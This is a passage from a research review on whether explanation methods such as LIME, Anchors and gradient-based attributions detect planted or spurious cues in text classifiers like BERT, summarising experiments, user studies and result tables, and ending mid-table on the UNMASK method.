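When LIME failed to rank both context-cue tokens at the top on SST2, it probably gave the lower one a negative coefficient. The precision of 0.88 implies that both tokens were at the top in 76% to 88% of the sentences. For the overall mean rank to be 7, the lower token must have averaged about 20th place or below in the remaining sentences. The sentences are only about 20 tokens long, so that token was typically near the bottom of the ranking, which runs from the strongest push towards the predicted class to the strongest push against it.

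LIME displays both positive and negative coefficients, so an auditor might see both halves of the cue, with one of them marked as evidence for the opposite class. This counts as a miss under the precision score, which is somewhat harsh if the auditor only wants a list of suspicious tokens. But the display would mislead anyone who wanted to understand the rule, because removing either half of a cue that decides the label should weaken the prediction.

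Bastings and colleagues got very similar results with test texts in which the cue always contradicted the original label. This suggests that LIME did not miss cues because the text already supported the same label, in which case deleting the cue would have changed nothing.

### The number of copies and the replacement for missing words

LIME's settings made a large difference. These are its average precisions on BERT over all nine combinations of cue and dataset:

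| What replaces the words | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 3,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mask placeholder | – | – | 0.78 |
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 helped most where the cue was hard to find or the texts were long. Precision rose from 0.44 to 0.70 for the ordered pair in IMDB reviews and from 0.67 to 0.98 for the single token in Toxicity. Using 3,000 copies added little, so sampling noise is not the main cause of LIME's remaining errors on pairs, and the default of 5,000 would probably not remove them.

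Bastings and colleagues suggest that UNK works better than the mask placeholder because UNK, unlike the placeholder, appears in BERT's input while it is trained on the classification task. This fits Hase and colleagues' argument that a model's output is partly arbitrary when its input is unlike its training data. LIME usually deletes words, which was the worst option on average and reduced the precision for the context cue on SST2 from 0.88 to 0.63.

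No replacement was best in every case, though, so an auditor who picked the one with the best average would still have the wrong one for some datasets. On IMDB reviews, deletion was slightly better than UNK for all three cues. On the LSTM, deletion raised the precision for the context cue in Toxicity from 0.85 to 0.96.

Fluent replacements might do better, but the evidence conflicts. Mihaila and colleagues found that LIME agreed more with human annotations when a large language model filled the gaps. *Double Trouble* (2021) describes a similar experiment on film-review sentences, in which filling the gaps with BERT led to slightly worse agreement than ordinary LIME. Both studies tested plausibility, so neither shows which replacement is better for finding spurious cues.

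### A perfect method for linear models that fails on BERT

Bastings and colleagues ran the same tests on several methods that use the model's gradients. For BERT and the LSTM, the gradient has one response for each of the numbers that represent a token. *Gradient times input* multiplies each response by its number and adds up the products. The *gradient norm* measures the overall size of the responses and ignores their direction. Each cell in the table shows the precision on SST2, IMDB and Toxicity, in that order.

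| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| Gradient norm | LSTM | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
| Gradient norm | BERT | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
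| LIME | LSTM | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |

The first two rows bear on the argument from linear models. In a linear text classifier, the gradient for a word is its weight, so gradient times input equals the word's contribution to the total. The method would therefore get a perfect score in any test that uses contributions as ground truth. It also got a perfect score for single tokens in the LSTM. In BERT, however, it ranked the single token first in only 29% to 59% of texts, even though that token almost always determined BERT's prediction. A method can therefore score perfectly on linear models, and even on one kind of neural network, and still fail on a language model.

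The gradient norm has the opposite pattern, with nearly perfect results on BERT and often poor ones on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues guess that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have direct connections that skip over intermediate steps. The gradient norm doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, which is why other researchers had dismissed it. This may help in finding pairs, since a token with the wrong sign doesn't fall to the bottom of the list. The gradient norm's high precision on the context cue also suggests that BERT responded to both tokens, which the accuracy check could not show.

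LIME did much better than gradient times input. It found single tokens almost perfectly in both the LSTM and BERT, which supports the idea that a method based only on inputs and outputs depends less on the architecture. The results support this only for the simplest cue, because LIME's precision for the context cue in Toxicity fell from 0.85 on the LSTM to 0.59 on BERT.

Small choices within one method can matter as much as the choice of method. Integrated Gradients found the single token in 99% of IMDB reviews when its reference input consisted of mask placeholders, but in 28% when it consisted of padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking their norm reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.

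In one SST2 sentence that Bastings and colleagues show, the gradient norm ranks "eastwood" as the most important token for BERT, while LIME and gradient times input rank it last. Without a planted cue, a developer who suspected the classifier of reacting to famous names couldn't tell which ranking to believe. The planted-cue results favour the gradient norm for BERT, but computing it requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often don't have. All the scores come from one training run per model, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

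### Data Staining

An earlier test, in *Data Staining* (Sippy, Bansal and Weld, 2020), changes the labels but not the texts. Sippy and colleagues picked two words at random from the vocabulary, found all the training reviews that contained both, and gave those reviews whichever label was less common among them. They accepted a model only if it followed this rule in at least 90% of the relevant cases. They then chose test reviews whose original label contradicted the rule and checked how many of the two words appeared among an explainer's top k words, for k from 1 to 5.

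The study compared LIME, SHAP and a greedy method similar to the one in the 2016 recall test. The classifiers were logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple feed-forward networks. All of them used word counts or similar representations that ignore word order, and none was a language model. The reviews were of films, mobile phones and books.

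On logistic regression, the three explainers did not differ significantly. On most of the more complex models, including the neural networks, the greedy method was the best or close to it, but on decision trees it did worse than LIME and SHAP. Testing only linear classifiers would have given a researcher no reason to prefer any of the three, although they differed on the models that need explaining.

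Sippy and colleagues found the greedy method's success surprising, because it removes one word at a time and the planted rule depends on a combination. The choice of test reviews probably explains it. The rest of each review supported the opposite label, so removing either word broke the rule and changed the prediction. If the reviews had contained a second cue for the same label, removing one word would not have been enough to change the prediction.

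If a word in a random pair nearly always occurs with some other word, the model may learn to rely on that other word, and the test would penalise an explainer for reporting this correctly. Invented tokens avoid this problem. Sippy and colleagues therefore average over five random pairs for each combination of dataset and model, and recommend using the scores only to compare explainers. Bastings and colleagues criticise the study for offering no strong guarantee that the planted words matter most to the model. The criticism is fair for networks, but for logistic regression and decision trees, Sippy and colleagues inspected the models directly and found that the planted words were always the most important.

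### Planted cues and natural ones

Planting cues has the advantage of testing an explainer on the type of model that people want to explain. Sarpong and Commey call the protocol important because it provides a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on, which human annotations can't supply. Bastings and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kind of cue worries them, plant it in their own data, train their own type of model, and use whichever method finds it. They don't claim to have found the best explainer for all purposes. Outside auditors usually can't follow the recommended procedure.

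The main objection to these tests is that planted cues are unrealistically clean. An invented token has no other meaning, always predicts the label, and occurs in a sixth of the training texts. A natural cue usually predicts the label imperfectly and occurs alongside real evidence, so the model may rely on it only partly. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) makes this criticism and describes the earlier planted cues as extreme cases.

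Strong natural cues do exist, however, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup data, which was nearly as clean as an invented token. The planted pairs may even be harder to find than natural ones in one respect, because their two tokens can be up to 50 tokens apart. The words of "3 out of 10" are adjacent, so an auditor who saw only "10" highlighted would naturally read the words before it.

Eshuijs and colleagues planted subtler cues by swapping actors' names in two-sentence excerpts from IMDB reviews, so that one name occurred only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. When these names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, relied on them heavily. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they contained the "negative" actor, and its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they contained the "positive" one.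 Even a name that occurred in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time reduced accuracy by 4 points.

To test the explainers, Eshuijs and colleagues put either the planted name or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews and compared the names' scores. LIME separated planted names from random ones about as well as a new method the researchers designed for this purpose, and better than Integrated Gradients. But LIME's scores for the two groups were closer together than the new method's, so choosing a cut-off in advance would be harder.

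This is encouraging because LIME detected a rare cue made of ordinary words in a different type of language model. But the test compares names only with other names, so LIME can pass even if the planted name ranks below several sentiment words and never appears in the short list a user sees. The test therefore shows that LIME can help an auditor who already suspects names, which is easier than alerting one who doesn't.

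In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) also used ordinary words. They wrote male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences, differing only in words such as "she" and "her", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. They scored each explainer by the share of total importance it assigned to the altered words. LIME was among the three best methods. Integrated Gradients was consistently the best, although it did worse than LIME in the test with actors' names.

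The scores also depended on which parts of BERT Wilming and colleagues retrained, even among models with almost the same accuracy. This is hard to interpret because their ground truth describes the data rather than the model. Only the altered words predict the label, but a BERT model that had learned gender stereotypes before retraining might also react to "kitchen". An explainer that highlighted "kitchen" would then lose points for describing the model faithfully. Bastings and colleagues guard against this problem better by comparing with a clean model.

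Researchers can also create a cue by filtering real data, without changing the texts or their labels. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), selecting a biased subset of Amazon reviews made "book" and "movie" spurious cues for RoBERTa. The study was about removing such cues, but the same data would make a realistic test for LIME.

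*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) reports that BERT also learned shortcuts based on a text's style or the concepts it mentions, rather than on specific words, and that its accuracy dropped sharply when these no longer matched the label. At best, LIME can highlight words that happen to reflect a writing style, but it can't identify the style itself. Bastings and colleagues deliberately limited their test to cues that highlighted words can show.

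The artificiality of these tests weakens the evidence for LIME's successes more than the evidence for its failures. LIME's near-perfect results for single tokens come from the easiest conditions and may not hold for a cue that contributes a little to many predictions. LIME had trouble with pairs of tokens even though the cue alone decided the label, and a weaker cue is unlikely to make the task easier.

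Nobody appears to have repeated Bastings and colleagues' protocol on a larger or more recent language model. The newest comparisons again score methods by changing the input. For example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares LIME with other methods on six large language models using measures such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, without planted cues. How well LIME finds planted cues in current models is therefore unknown.

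### The missing test of Anchors

No published study seems to have planted a known cue in a transformer and checked whether Anchors finds it. Researchers have run Anchors on BERT and RoBERTa, but they scored its explanations by removing words. The tests with known rules used simple classifiers.

Judging by its behaviour on simple rules, Anchors should find a planted pair that contradicts the rest of the text, but it could easily leave the pair out if other words support the same label. It has no coefficients whose signs could be wrong. These predictions assume that the model treats UNK as a missing word, which is uncertain for a language model.

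The closest existing evidence comes from Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. They studied three detectors, two of them RoBERTa models, that classify a text as written by a person or a machine. They ran the detectors on documents that combined sentences from human-written and machine-written texts. An explanation counted as correct if its most important token came from a sentence whose source matched the detector's classification. Since an anchor doesn't rank its words, its score was the share of its words that came from matching sentences.

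| Explainer | First RoBERTa detector | Second RoBERTa detector | Average of all three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Anchors | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Random scores | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Anchors beat random scores by a small but statistically significant margin on average, and LIME did not beat them. LIME did much better on single planted tokens. One reason may be that no single token decides whether a text looks machine-written. Another may be that the ground truth is only an assumption, since a detector could label a text "machine" because of some feature of a human-written sentence or the odd jumps between spliced sentences. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about faithfulness than a test with a planted cue would be.

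Repeated runs on the same text also disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, LIME scored 0.14 and Anchors 0.16. LIME used at most 1,000 copies per text in these tests, which may have contributed to its low score. An auditor who ran either method once could get a list of words that a second run would not reproduce.

Anchors is slow, which may explain why nobody has tested it on planted cues. With its default settings, it often failed to finish a document of 50 to 150 words within an hour. Schoenegger and colleagues had to lower the precision threshold from the usual 0.95 to 0.75, limit each candidate rule to 200 samples, and change at most 20% of the tokens in each altered copy of the document. Even then, one explanation of a RoBERTa detector took about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for LIME. These changes also alter what an anchor means, since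 a rule can now qualify even if a quarter of the copies get a different label, and each copy keeps most of the original text. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Anchors with its standard settings would perform on a language model.

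## Whether people can find a cue they were not told about

In the tests with planted cues, the researchers knew which token to look for and only had to check how high the explainer ranked it. An auditor usually starts with only a model and many texts. To find a spurious cue, the auditor has to pick a text that contains it, the explainer has to list it, and the auditor has to recognise it as something the model shouldn't use. Most studies with people concern the last step, recognition, and the early LIME studies made it easy.

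### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks, which of the two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism would do better in the real world. The original, a support vector machine, had done better on its own test posts, but the version cleaned by hand had done better on new web pages. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations of six posts side by side, and each explanation showed at most six words.

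The workers were good at picking the cleaned version with explanations from either LIME or the greedy method in the 2016 recall test, but they did better with LIME. In an earlier study, people who looked through many mistakes on the newsgroup data did not notice anything wrong with the data. The explanations therefore seem to have given the workers information that raw predictions don't.

In a second experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words per post, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without the words each person had marked. Five more people then did the same for each of the ten new classifiers, and another five for each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and a round took 3.6 minutes on average. With the better way of choosing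 posts, an average of 200 words were deleted, and at least half of the users had picked 174 of them.

This agreement suggests that the words were easy to judge. The workers decided by meaning alone, and "Posting" and "Host" obviously have nothing to do with religion. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) object in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that the choice was between a model that clearly matched people's expectations and one that clearly didn't. When the difference is less obvious, people may not be able to rely on their expectations. For example, workers could easily leave in a name that sounds religious but belongs to a frequent poster.

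### How many texts an auditor has to read

"Posting" was also easy to come across. It occurs in 22% of the training texts, so there is about a 77% chance that at least one of six random posts contains it. The actors' names planted in GPT-2's training data occurred in only 0.3% of the reviews. The chance that six random texts include a cue that rare is 2%, and an auditor would have to read explanations of about 230 random texts for an even chance of seeing it once.

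Ribeiro and colleagues therefore developed a way to choose the texts, called submodular pick. It first runs LIME on every candidate text and gives each word j an importance of

I(j) = √(sum of the absolute LIME coefficients of j over all the texts)

Submodular pick then selects texts one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most importance from words not yet covered. Workers who saw texts chosen this way were much better at picking the right classifier than workers who saw random texts. But the formula gives more importance to words that matter in many texts. With a coefficient of 0.25 in each text, a word that appears in 64 texts has an importance of 4, while a cue that appears in four has an importance of 1. Submodular pick should therefore help most with widespread cues. It also takes a lot of computation for a language model, because every candidate text needs its own LIME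 explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a simulation to test the same procedure with weaker cues. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so with classes of equal size, two-thirds of the reviews containing it came from the same class. In the test data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of both classes and did not help predict the class. The researchers trained pairs of random forests until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points.

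A simulated user looked at explanations from both forests, marked every artificial feature that appeared in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than the greedy method, and LIME with submodular pick did best. This is good evidence that LIME can list weak cues in a non-linear model. The experiment did not test whether people would recognise those cues, since the simulated user could already identify every artificial feature.

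### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled pictures as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

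| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Twelve students had already thought of snow, probably because the two mistakes revealed it. Snow is also easy to recognise as irrelevant once someone points to it. The classifier was a logistic regression that used features from an early layer of Inception, Google's image network. The part that learned to rely on snow was therefore linear, although people often cite the study as evidence about neural networks.

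Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger version of this experiment with separate groups. Participants tried to predict the output of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. By the third session, people without explanations were right 63% of the time. People with heatmaps, which highlight the important parts of a picture, were right 68% to 84% of the time, depending on the method. The methods didn't include LIME, but the most similar one, which covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes, reached 78%.

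Colin and colleagues also used photos from ImageNet, a large image collection. A good classifier had labelled half of the chosen photos wrongly. Over the three sessions as a whole, people did no better with any of the six methods than with no explanation. Heatmaps helped people when a single visible cue fully explained the model's behaviour, but not when they had to work out why an ordinary model failed.

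### The user study of Anchors

In their user study for Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to predict a model's behaviour, not to find a cue. The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They worked with two tabular datasets, on income and reoffending, and with a system that answers questions about pictures. None of the models was a text classifier, although the explanations for the picture system highlighted words in the question.

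For each tabular dataset, participants looked at ten predictions, then predicted the model's output on ten new cases. They did this again after seeing one explanation and after seeing two. For each of the two pictures, they predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. They could always answer "I don't know". Human precision is the share of their other answers that were right, and perceived coverage is the share of cases where they gave an answer other than "I don't know". The table shows the results after one explanation. The share of all cases answered correctly is approximate because it is calculated by multiplying precision by coverage.

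| | Explanation | Income | Reoffending | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human precision (%) | None | 54.8 | 83.1 | 61.5 | 68.4 |
| | LIME | 68.3 | 98.1 | 57.5 | 76.3 |
| | Anchors | 100.0 | 97.8 | 93.0 | 98.9 |
| Perceived coverage (%) | None | 79.6 | 63.5 | 39.8 | 30.8 |
| | LIME | 89.2 | 55.4 | 71.5 | 54.2 |
| | Anchors | 43.1 | 24.6 | 31.9 | 27.3 |
| Seconds per prediction | None | 29.8 | 35.7 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
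| | LIME | 28.5 | 24.6 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| | Anchors | 13.0 | 14.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| All cases answered correctly (%) | None | 44 | 53 | 24 | 21 |
| | LIME | 61 | 54 | 41 | 41 |
| | Anchors | 43 | 24 | 30 | 27 |

With Anchors, participants answered quickly and were nearly always right when they answered. They also knew when an anchor didn't apply, which is the advantage Ribeiro and colleagues had hoped for. But participants with LIME correctly predicted more cases in all four tasks, because they answered about twice as often. After two explanations, participants with Anchors were right in 87.4% of their answers on the income task and 95.8% on the reoffending task, compared with 89.9% and 72.9% for those with LIME, who still answered more often.

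Human precision can be high even when participants haven't noticed a spurious cue. If a model relies on both the cue and a sensible word, but the anchor contains only the sensible word, a person can predict the model's output perfectly wherever the anchor applies and never learn about the cue.

The best example of Anchors exposing an unexpected cue is an illustration in the same paper. Another question-answering system looked at a picture of a dog and answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor was the word "What". The system also answered "dog" when the question was about a floor or a toenail. This is a shortcut in a neural model that reads language, and the anchor makes it obvious. But Ribeiro and colleagues chose the example themselves, so it doesn't show how often an auditor would find an unexpected cue this way.

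### Stricter tests of prediction

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) criticise letting participants answer "I don't know" because it favours explanations that apply to few cases. They made participants answer every time, and they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions so that guessing the true label wouldn't help. Their text model was a recurrent neural network that classified sentences from film reviews with 81% accuracy. The participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics.

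Without explanations, participants predicted the network's output correctly about 63% of the time. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point and Anchors by 1.7, both with margins of error of more than nine points. The study found no clear effect, but it was too small to rule out a useful one. On tabular data, by contrast, LIME produced a significant gain of 11 points. Participants' ratings of the explanations also didn't predict whether they would answer correctly, so an auditor's impression that an explanation is helpful may be unreliable.

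Anchors are hard to use for finding an unknown cue because an anchor gives no information about a sentence that lacks its words. For example, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Participants had to predict the label after "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed, so the anchor no longer applied. An auditor who asks what happens when a cue is removed has the same problem.

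González and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with a language model. They trained BERT to answer every question about a passage with the first occurrence of the question's last word, a rule few people would expect. Participants tried to predict the model's answer and saw the real one after each attempt. Those without explanations were right 16% of the time. Those who saw the ten most important words highlighted were right 58% or 69% of the time, depending on which of two gradient-based methods chose the words.

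People can therefore adjust to a strange model when explanations show them what it does. However, participants could see the highlights while making their predictions, and the highlights may have included the model's answer. Participants didn't have to state the rule, so we can't tell how many found it. The study also didn't test LIME or Anchors.

### When the cue is unknown

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when nobody tells the user about the cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background as the cue in a single class. To verify that a model relied on a cue, they added it to images the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if more than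 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

Four of the explanation methods produce heatmaps from the model's gradients. Adebayo and colleagues compared these heatmaps with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They made the same comparison for normal models, which ignore the cue, to see how often a heatmap would raise a false alarm. These are the results for the tag:

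| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays: spurious model | Hand X-rays: normal model | Dogs: spurious model | Dogs: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model didn't. On the dog photos, the plain gradient pointed to the tag slightly more in the normal model than in the spurious one. An auditor who saw only that heatmap would have no good reason to conclude that the model relied on the tag. The heatmaps were much worse at finding the blur. For spurious models that relied on the blur, the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal heatmap was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets.

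Adebayo and colleagues imitated an auditor who doesn't know the cue by explaining images without it and comparing the heatmaps of spurious and normal models. High similarity means that the heatmaps wouldn't alert the auditor to a problem. For the tag, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. The researchers conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown cue. The lower scores don't clearly support this, because they count as weak similarity on the study's own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. But two networks trained separately may always differ somewhat, and a real auditor has no normal model to compare with.

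Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants had heard about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images with the most influence on the prediction, TCAV scores, or no explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as a tag, that the user defines with example images.

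Among people who had not been warned about cues, the median rating of the spurious model was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without one. No type of explanation led them to clearly reject the model, but "ineffective" is a little too strong, since the heatmap and TCAV groups gave normal models a 4, compared with 3 for the spurious model. Among people who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. The warning also lowered the median rating of the normal model from 4 to 3 among people who saw no explanation.

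*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study with the same lead author, found that heatmaps can highlight a spurious background while users remain unsure whether to reject the model. Showing people a cue is therefore not enough, because they also have to conclude that the model shouldn't use it.

### A trained classifier instead of a person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measure was at fault. In one of their examples, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 for a known cue, close to an ideal heatmap's 1.000. The measure also uses different units for different types of explanation, so it can't compare heatmaps with influential training examples.

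Their alternative replaces the auditor with a classifier:

1. Train 100 models that rely on a certain cue and 100 that don't, on simple pictures of shapes.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each type.
3. Train a classifier to tell from an explanation which type of model it came from.
4. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one dataset and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the other. Influential training examples scored between 0.68 and 0.89, and a concept-based method scored between 0.57 and 0.74. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain substantial information about unknown cues.

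Cardozo and colleagues measure whether the information is present, while Adebayo and colleagues ask whether a person would notice it, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often can't see the differences their classifier uses. The cue is also unknown only in a limited sense, because the classifier has learned from 70 models with this cue and 70 without it. An auditor with one model and an unfamiliar cue has no such training data.

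The high scores may not come from highlighted cues. On images that lack the cue and belong to classes unrelated to it, ideal heatmaps would look the same for both types of model, so the classifier could do no better than chance. With real heatmaps on the second dataset, it was right at least 98% of the time, so it must have detected some side effect of training with the cue. That might be useful for an automatic alarm, but an auditor couldn't use it to identify the cue.

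### From images to text

Neither study tested LIME or Anchors, and both used only images, so their scores don't apply to text classifiers. One limitation still applies to text, because LIME and Anchors can only return words from the text they explain. If none of the chosen texts contains the cue, neither method can name it. An auditor who suspects a word can search for texts that contain it, but one who doesn't has to rely on luck or a very large sample.

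The problem of invisible cues differs in text. A user can read every word that LIME highlights, so a token like "Posting" resembles the hospital tag. Writing style is more like the blur, because no single word shows it. Text also has visible cues that look reasonable, such as "book" in a product review, and people may overlook them.

False alarms are probably less common with LIME than with the heatmaps, because deleting a word that the model ignores should barely change the output. But LIME can still give such words small coefficients, and the default Anchors code sometimes includes them in its anchors. Even when an explanation is correct, a user can raise a false alarm by mistaking legitimate evidence for a shortcut.

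The most relevant experiment on text is in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021). A logistic regression on TF-IDF values classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 87.8% accuracy, and BERT did so with 89.8% accuracy. People do only slightly better than chance at this task, so the 173 participants had few expectations about which words should matter. They edited reviews to make the model less confident, without changing what the reviews said about the stay. Each participant practised on 20 reviews and edited ten test reviews, one after every two practice reviews. Most groups of participants saw highlighted words in the practice reviews, but no group saw them in the test reviews. The table shows how far participants lowered the model's confidence, in percentage points.

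| Model | What participants saw during practice | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No explanation | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression | The model's true weights | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT | No explanation | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT | Weights of a linear imitation of BERT | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT | The same weights and a list of 40 cue words | 29.9 | 23.6 |

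For the linear classifier, seeing the true weights helped participants a great deal during practice and a little on the test reviews. For BERT, LIME didn't help at all, even while its highlights were on the screen. Participants did use the highlights, and 67% of their first substitutions changed a word among the top fifth, more than with any other method, but the words they changed had less effect on BERT. This is strong evidence against assuming that LIME's explanations of a language model are as useful as a linear model's true weights. The evidence would be even stronger if one of the groups had used LIME on the logistic regression.

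The last two rows are surprising. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to copy BERT's labels on 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. Its weights and the 20 strongest words for each class were by far the most useful explanation. Much of BERT's behaviour on this task therefore depended on individual words, but people did not learn those words from LIME. One reason may be that LIME explains one review at a time, so users have to notice which words recur. An auditor could also train a linear model to copy a neural one, but the linear model couldn't represent cues that consist of word combinations.

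Even with a correct list, the auditor must judge whether each word is real evidence or a spurious cue. In one review, the highlights linked "My" and "family" to the fake class. These words may be real evidence, if people who invent a review write about their companions because they can't describe the hotel, or they may only reflect how this dataset was collected. Participants could at least find out whether the words mattered to the model, because the interface updated the prediction as they typed. *UNMASK* (2026) also automates the search for possible spurious cues by having a language model read training texts and propose patterns that occur often but aren't needed for the task.

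## Checking suspected cues by editing the inputs of trained language models

An auditor who already suspects a cue can test for it without LIME or Anchors. They rewrite texts to remove the cue without changing the correct label, then compare the model's predictions before and after. If the model doesn't use the cue, its predictions should hardly change. LIME also edits texts, but its random deletions often remove the meaning along with the cue.

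### How UNMASK finds and tests a cue

In *UNMASK*, Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava automate both this test and the search for suspects. Their main dataset is MNLI, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). The procedure has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example.
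2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o repairs it where necessary. After the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 original MNLI candidates remained.
3. A statistical test picks out patterns that occur unusually often with one label, with a correction for the number of patterns tested. Each pattern has to pass again on examples held back from the first test, and the ten with the best scores go forward.
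4. The trained model classifies examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. If it doesn't predict the associated label unusually often, the pattern drops out.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears and the label stays. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without seeing the original one.
6. A paired t-test compares the model's probability for the associated label before and after each edit. The pattern counts as used if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant (p < 0.01).

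Steps 1 to 3 concern only the data, as did the word count that made "Posting" a suspected cue in the newsgroup posts. Steps 4 to 6 provide the evidence about the model.

### Nine cues in BERT and six in RoBERTa

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten MNLI patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The verdicts were the same in all three training runs of each model. The table shows six of the ten patterns.

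| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop in BERT's probability (points) | Edited pairs | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
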